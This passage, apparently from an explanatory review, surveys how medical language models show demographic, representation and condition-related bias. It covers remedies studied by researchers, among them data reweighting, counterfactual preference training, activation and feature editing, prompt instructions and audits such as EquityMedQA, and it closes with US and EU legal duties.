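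Chen and colleagues also reviewed the records of 113 patients and ran RaDaR on the information available at each visit. In 61% of cases, its list of up to ten diseases included the final diagnosis before the doctors first recorded a suspicion of it. The average lead was 1.9 months. This comparison favours the model, since a list of ten is more likely to contain the answer than a doctor's written suspicion, and the study did not measure the burden of following up wrong suggestions. The patients had spent an average of 40 months looking for a diagnosis before they reached these hospitals. A model might save far more time by helping local doctors during that period, but the study did not test this.

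At one hospital, RaDaR's five suggestions included the right disease in 66.9% of cases when it had the full notes, but in 35.1% when it had only a list of findings. Tests that use such lists, as Jiang and colleagues' did, may therefore understate how well a model would do with full notes.

Doctors can also use older diagnostic software. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that language models were still less accurate than this software. RaDaR has since done better than such software on the same benchmark, including the right disease among its five suggestions in 48.2% of cases. The small general models in Jiang and colleagues' test did far worse than a simple matching program, so a hospital that relied on one of them could be giving up a better tool.

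For common health questions in Africa, the alternative to a language model may be a short answer from a busy clinician. In blind ratings for *AfriMed-QA*, members of the public found the models' answers more relevant and helpful than the clinicians' answers, which tended to be brief. The raters did not judge whether the answers were correct, and clinicians typing replies for a study can't examine anyone or ask follow-up questions.

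Comparing a chatbot with the available care shows whether a patient should use it, but not whether it is free of representation bias. Suppose it identifies a common disease in 80% of cases and a rare one in 20%, while local doctors manage 75% and 10%. Patients with either disease are better off with the chatbot. But if more text about the rare disease would raise the 20% to 50%, patients with that disease are still worse off than they could be because so little text exists. The benefit disappears if a confident wrong answer persuades someone to stop looking for a specialist.

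The objection is much weaker for languages. A rare disease is difficult for everyone, but a Zulu-speaking nurse would find a question about chest pain no harder in Zulu than in English, because the medicine is the same. GPT-5.4's results show that changing the language need not make a question much harder for a model either.

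## Ways to reduce each kind of bias

A developer can change a model's training text, its tuning or its internal workings. A hospital that buys the finished product usually controls only the prompt, the patient details it gives the model and its own tests. Most of the remedies researchers have tried target demographic bias, while medical-condition bias has received the least attention. Adding training text works best against representation bias.

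### Adding text, rebalancing it and looking it up

Adding the missing text to a model's training data can work well. Further training on medical questions in 12 languages made a small Qwen model much more accurate, and MINT did far better on rare diseases included in its extra training.

If a group has some text but only a small share, a developer can make its examples count for more. Training then minimises a weighted sum,

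L = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. If 50 of 1,000 training cases concern one group, a weight of 19 gives that group as much influence as the other 950 cases together. Oversampling, which means repeating each of the 50 cases 19 times, has much the same effect. Neither method adds information. The model just learns more from the same 50 patients, including whatever was unusual about them.

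*FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, found that both methods narrowed some gaps between demographic groups but left others fairly large or made the reports noticeably worse. Some general and medical models had small gaps but wrote much poorer reports for everyone, so a developer who looked only at the gaps would have chosen a bad model. The paper's own training method reduced the gaps between age groups and between genders and kept performance close to the best model's.

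*EQPO* (2025) describes a training method for clinical models that weights patient groups by how common they are and how hard their cases are. If the records don't state patients' demographics, the method clusters similar cases and weights the clusters instead. Fairness improved during this training but got worse under the standard methods.

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and searches for relevant documents when a user asks a question. It could give a chatbot the current kidney equation or the malaria guideline for a child's district. It works only if such a document exists and the search finds it. The search program tested in *AfrIFact* did much worse in ten African languages than in English. Even with a good document, a model can still react to an irrelevant label. OpenEvidence draws on published evidence, yet its mental-health recommendations differed sharply between groups.

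Worked examples in a prompt can introduce their own imbalance. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual ways of choosing examples for questions about medical images produce a demographically unbalanced set. Choosing a balanced set reduced differences by gender, race and ethnicity with little loss of accuracy. The same problem could occur with text, for example if a hospital gives its chatbot five sample triage decisions that are all about men.

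### Training on counterfactual pairs

Preference training can teach a model to give similar answers to patients who differ only in race or sex. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, developed an early version for medicine:

1. A "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that contains no demographic details. This is the reference answer.
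2. A program picks a gender, race or ethnicity at random, and the teacher adds it to the question without changing the medical content.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
4. Another program measures which answer is closer in meaning to the reference. That answer becomes the winner and the other the loser.

They did this for about 1,500 questions and then trained the model to prefer the winners. For each pair of answers,

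loss = −log σ(β(a − b) − γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here a and b are the model's average log-probabilities per token for the winner and the loser, β sets the scale, and γ is the winner's target lead. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 1.04 when the winner leads by 0.2 and falls to 0.31 when it leads by 1.0.

Before this training, OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, showed gaps of more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups on 6 of 10 questions about advanced imaging. The largest gap was 35 points. Training reduced the gaps in imaging, referrals and pain treatment for all four small open-weight models tested, with no major loss of accuracy on 500 biomedical questions. It worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher.

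Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred answer may not be the fairer one. The method compares two answers about the same patient and prefers the one closer to the reference. It also assumes that the reference, which is the answer for a patient with no stated demographics, suits everyone. GPT-3.5 answered sexual-health questions as though a young woman had asked them, so training on such references would teach a model to give older men advice meant for young women.

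More recent work suggests that ordinary tuning can increase demographic bias. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Qwen model to follow instructions, using 10,000 examples that never mentioned people. The model treated groups much alike but was not very helpful. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to give answers that a reward model scored highly. Its answers became more helpful but differed more between Black and white people and between men and women.

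The studies of clinical models lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison. It supports the suspicion that tuning causes some of the bias in chatbots, although it covers only general prompts, one small model and one reward model. The reward model contributed to the bias, because it tended to give the same answer a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male.

The most successful remedy in the study scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Suppose the answers written for a woman get an average score of 7.0. A program takes the answers written for a man, changes "he" to "she", and submits them under the woman's prompt, where they average 6.4. The gap of 0.6 can't come from a general preference for one prompt, since the prompt is the same. Training then reduces

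½ × (gap under the woman's prompt)² + ½ × (gap under the man's prompt)².

Three language models acting as judges rated this method best for consistent free-text answers, and it was about as helpful as ordinary tuning. But like the other methods Demir and colleagues tried, it only slowed the growth of bias. One of the other methods pushed the model to choose the same next word for both people. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice bias tests but still added remarks about demographics to its longer answers. A clinical chatbot could likewise pass a multiple-choice audit and still treat patients differently in conversation.

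The researchers first had to decide which of about 2,500 prompt pairs should get the same answer. They labelled each pair "invariant", "dependent" or "agnostic", where "agnostic" meant the two answers could match or differ, and trained only on the invariant pairs. They accept that people can reasonably dispute these labels. In medicine, a wrong label could teach a chatbot to ignore a patient's sex when it matters.

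A developer could also correct the reward model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, trained reward models under fairness constraints and proved that the fairness carries over to the tuned model, with some loss of accuracy. However, one of their constraints, demographic parity, requires equal average results across groups, which would be wrong for a disease that is more common in one group.

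Training a model on its actual task may also reduce bias, as it did when Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases. Adding a demographic detail moved 8.6% of the original model's answers towards less urgent care and 6.9% towards more urgent care. After training, those shares fell to 2.8% and 0.8%, so the remaining changes leaned more strongly towards less urgent care.

Pairs could also reduce the effect of a stigmatised diagnosis. For example, a developer could train a model to answer a question about a sprained wrist the same way whether or not the patient's history includes schizophrenia. Poulain and colleagues and Demir and colleagues varied only demographic details in their pairs. Unequal caution about different illnesses is harder to train away because the correct answers for two illnesses usually differ. A more promising remedy is to tell the model how much worse a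 missed emergency is than an unneeded visit, as Yamin and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

### Editing race and sex inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer computes numbers called activations. If a few of these encode the patient's race or sex, a developer might change them without retraining the model.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of the open-weight model OLMo-7B to change the gender of the patients it invented. Women originally made up 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients. The researchers recorded the activations for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them into one middle layer while the model wrote new cases. At double strength, the copied activations made every patient a man and hardly affected the quality of the writing.

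The experiment shows that researchers can find where the model stores sex, but it did not correct the bias. About 76% of real American patients with the disease are women, so the model went from too few men to far too many. Race was more spread out, with effects in early and middle layers, and the researchers could change it only some of the time.

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally matching one idea. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

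Strengthening this feature raised the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. A feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, so a doctor reading them would not have known that race played a part. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the feature also responds to arrests and gunshot wounds, so strengthening it may have directly made the patient seem violent.

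Ahsan and Wallace then removed the feature while the models invented patients, and compared the effect with that of telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No remedy | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

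Removal lowered the shares more than the instruction did. A lower share is not always more accurate, because the last two conditions are more common in Black women, and the comparison did not include the real shares.

The advantage disappeared in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes or deciding whether to give pain medication. Removing a wider set of race features changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial gap in four of five tests and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer notes, information about race is mixed up with clinical concepts, so removing it could damage those concepts.

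*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) also found that information about race was spread across many internal units, and that their locations differed among the three models tested. The models were asked to guess a patient's race from clues such as language or country. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Reversing the units linked to explicit racial words corrected most of the models' main errors, but stronger changes made one model answer "unknown" in 63% of cases. The task had only three possible answers, so suppressing "Asian" left few possible wrong answers. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same change would make diagnosis or treatment fairer.

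Feature editing is therefore more useful for finding demographic bias than for removing it. It also requires access to a model's internals, which most hospitals have only with open-weight models. It can't supply knowledge that the model never learned about a rare disease.

### Telling a model to ignore demographics

Instructing the model is the easiest remedy and needs no access to its internals. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews instructed the five models to use only signs of clinical severity and not to let demographics influence their judgement. The table shows each result before and after the instruction. Agreement with the Boston nurses is a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

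| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Agreement with nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% → 11.7% | 1.34 → 1.10 | 0.598 → 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 11.3% | 2.15 → 2.12 | 0.535 → 0.510 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% → 38.1% | 1.11 → 0.80 | 0.458 → 0.417 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% → 34.3% | 0.92 → 1.05 | 0.496 → 0.431 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% → 48.9% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.436 → 0.372 |

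The instruction reduced Gemini's bias without reducing its accuracy. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek, the model with the largest bias against women. GPT-4.1-Nano had been close to even, but with the instruction it made about 4 more flips against men than against women per 100 pairs. Mistral's and Nemotron's agreement with the nurses fell by more than 0.05, the limit Young and Matthews had set as acceptable.

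Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction made some models more sensitive to gender by drawing attention to it. The longer prompt could also have raised the flip rates by making the answers less stable in general. Young and Matthews measured a noise floor only for Gemini, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Asking the models to reason step by step gave worse results. Agreement with the nurses fell in all five models, and flip rates rose to between 47% and 64% in four of them. Gemini put 93% of patients at the most urgent level. A result this extreme may have a simpler cause than bad reasoning, such as software that misread the longer replies.

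### Removing demographic details

Removing a patient's sex from the input prevents a model from using it directly. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex, Gemini's flip rate fell to about its noise floor, and its agreement with the nurses fell only from 0.598 to 0.584. DeepSeek's bias against women disappeared, but its agreement fell from 0.535 to 0.446. Nemotron's agreement fell by more than half, to 0.208. Removing age probably caused some of these losses, because age is a legitimate factor in triage.

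The equal treatment of men and women is weak evidence of reduced bias, because neither sex can come out consistently worse when the two versions of a case are practically identical. The test also can't show whether other clues bring the bias back, because both versions list the same medicines and complaint, while real men and women often differ in both.

In a further test, Young and Matthews removed the name and sex but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and they conclude that age contributes to its bias against women. The two tests differ too much to support this conclusion. When they removed everything, they compared the model's answers to two stripped versions of a case, but when they kept the age, they compared its answer to the stripped version with its answer to the original case.

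Removing a patient's demographic details is dangerous when they affect care. Without the patient's sex, a chatbot could miss an ectopic pregnancy, and without the patient's age, it can't tell whether a smoker is a candidate for a lung cancer scan. A hospital could replace the patient's sex with the relevant fact, such as "could be pregnant", but someone has to know in advance which fact is relevant.

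Another option is to run every case twice, once with a male patient and once with a female patient, and use the more urgent answer. The result then can't depend on the patient's sex, except by chance. For a model with a 12% flip rate, about 6% of patients would get a more urgent level than before if the flips were evenly split. The cost of running the model would also double. This method fails for conditions such as ectopic pregnancy, where the two answers ought to differ.

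### EquityMedQA and local audits

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for long written answers, which multiple-choice audits do not cover. Its collection, EquityMedQA, has 4,619 examples in seven sets. Many are adversarial questions, written to provoke a biased answer, for instance by assuming a false belief about a group. One set covers tropical diseases, and two contain counterfactual pairs.

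Raters look for six faults:

- The answer is wrong for some groups.
- It leaves out the experience of some groups.
- It uses stereotypes.
- It describes a health gap without mentioning causes outside the patient's control, such as poor access to care.
- It fails to correct a prejudiced question.
- It could lead to some groups getting less information or care.

The researchers collected 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Health equity specialists found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. The EquityMedQA questions drew out more bias, as intended, so the 12.6% rate doesn't estimate how often patients get biased answers.

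The choice of raters also affected the reported rate of bias. Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers to a mix of ordinary and adversarial questions, while the equity specialists reported it in 22.0%. The two groups reported similar rates on EquityMedQA as a whole. A hospital that asked only its physicians might therefore miss bias that other raters would notice, though the specialists' higher rate is not necessarily more accurate.

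EquityMedQA is useful for representation bias as well as demographic bias, because it includes questions about tropical diseases and one of the six faults it covers is being wrong for some groups. None of the six is about a model being more cautious with some illnesses than with others. The collection is public, and Poulain and colleagues took their training questions from it, so a model tuned on those questions needs a different test.

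A result for one configuration may not hold for another, as the pain audit showed. *mFARM* (2025), which tested four open-weight models with more than 50,000 prompts, found that fairness can change drastically with the amount of patient information in the prompt. It also found differences when developers stored the parameters less precisely to save memory.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, changing only the sex, changing only the name, and removing both each altered 18% to 19% of Gemini's answers, while changing the name and sex together altered 11.7%. Young and Matthews propose that a matching name and sex make the model's answers steadier. But they ran the three extra tests through a different commercial service from the main test, and the two services may have given different answers in many cases even when the prompt was the same.

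An audit should use the same model version, service, settings and prompt as the hospital, and the hospital should repeat the audit when any of these change. Young and Matthews also recommend that a clinician confirm every rating at the two most urgent levels and that hospitals keep monitoring flip rates after deployment. Confirming only those ratings would not protect a woman whose heart attack the model had rated less urgent.

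### Legal duties

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to cover language models and paper flowcharts. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

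The rule does not require a particular test or set a maximum flip rate. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and on what the developer has told it. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. This could make it harder to use the rule against a model that sends transgender patients for needless mental-health assessments.

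The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include emergency triage systems and AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and must ensure the data represent the intended patients well enough. Hospitals must monitor how these systems work and assign trained people to oversee them.

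The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed that most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices. A hospital should check the current text of both the Act and the American rule before relying on either.

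Neither law does much about general consumer chatbots. Section 1557 binds organisations that receive federal health funds, so it could cover a chatbot that a hospital offers its patients, but it generally doesn't cover one that a person uses at home. Under the AI Act, a chatbot sold for diagnosis would probably count as a medical device, while a general chatbot would not become high-risk just because people ask it about their symptoms. The general chatbot's provider must still tell users that they are talking to a machine and publish a summary of the training content, but the summary is unlikely to be detailed enough to show whether a disease or group is missing.

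The American rule largely does not cover medical-condition bias, except where the condition counts as a disability, as HIV and schizophrenia can. A hospital whose model gave these patients worse care without a medical reason could be breaking the law. Being less cautious about asthma than about stroke would not normally be discrimination against a protected group. As written, the AI Act goes further, because its duty to examine data covers any bias likely to harm health, which could include a shortage of slowly worsening asthma cases.
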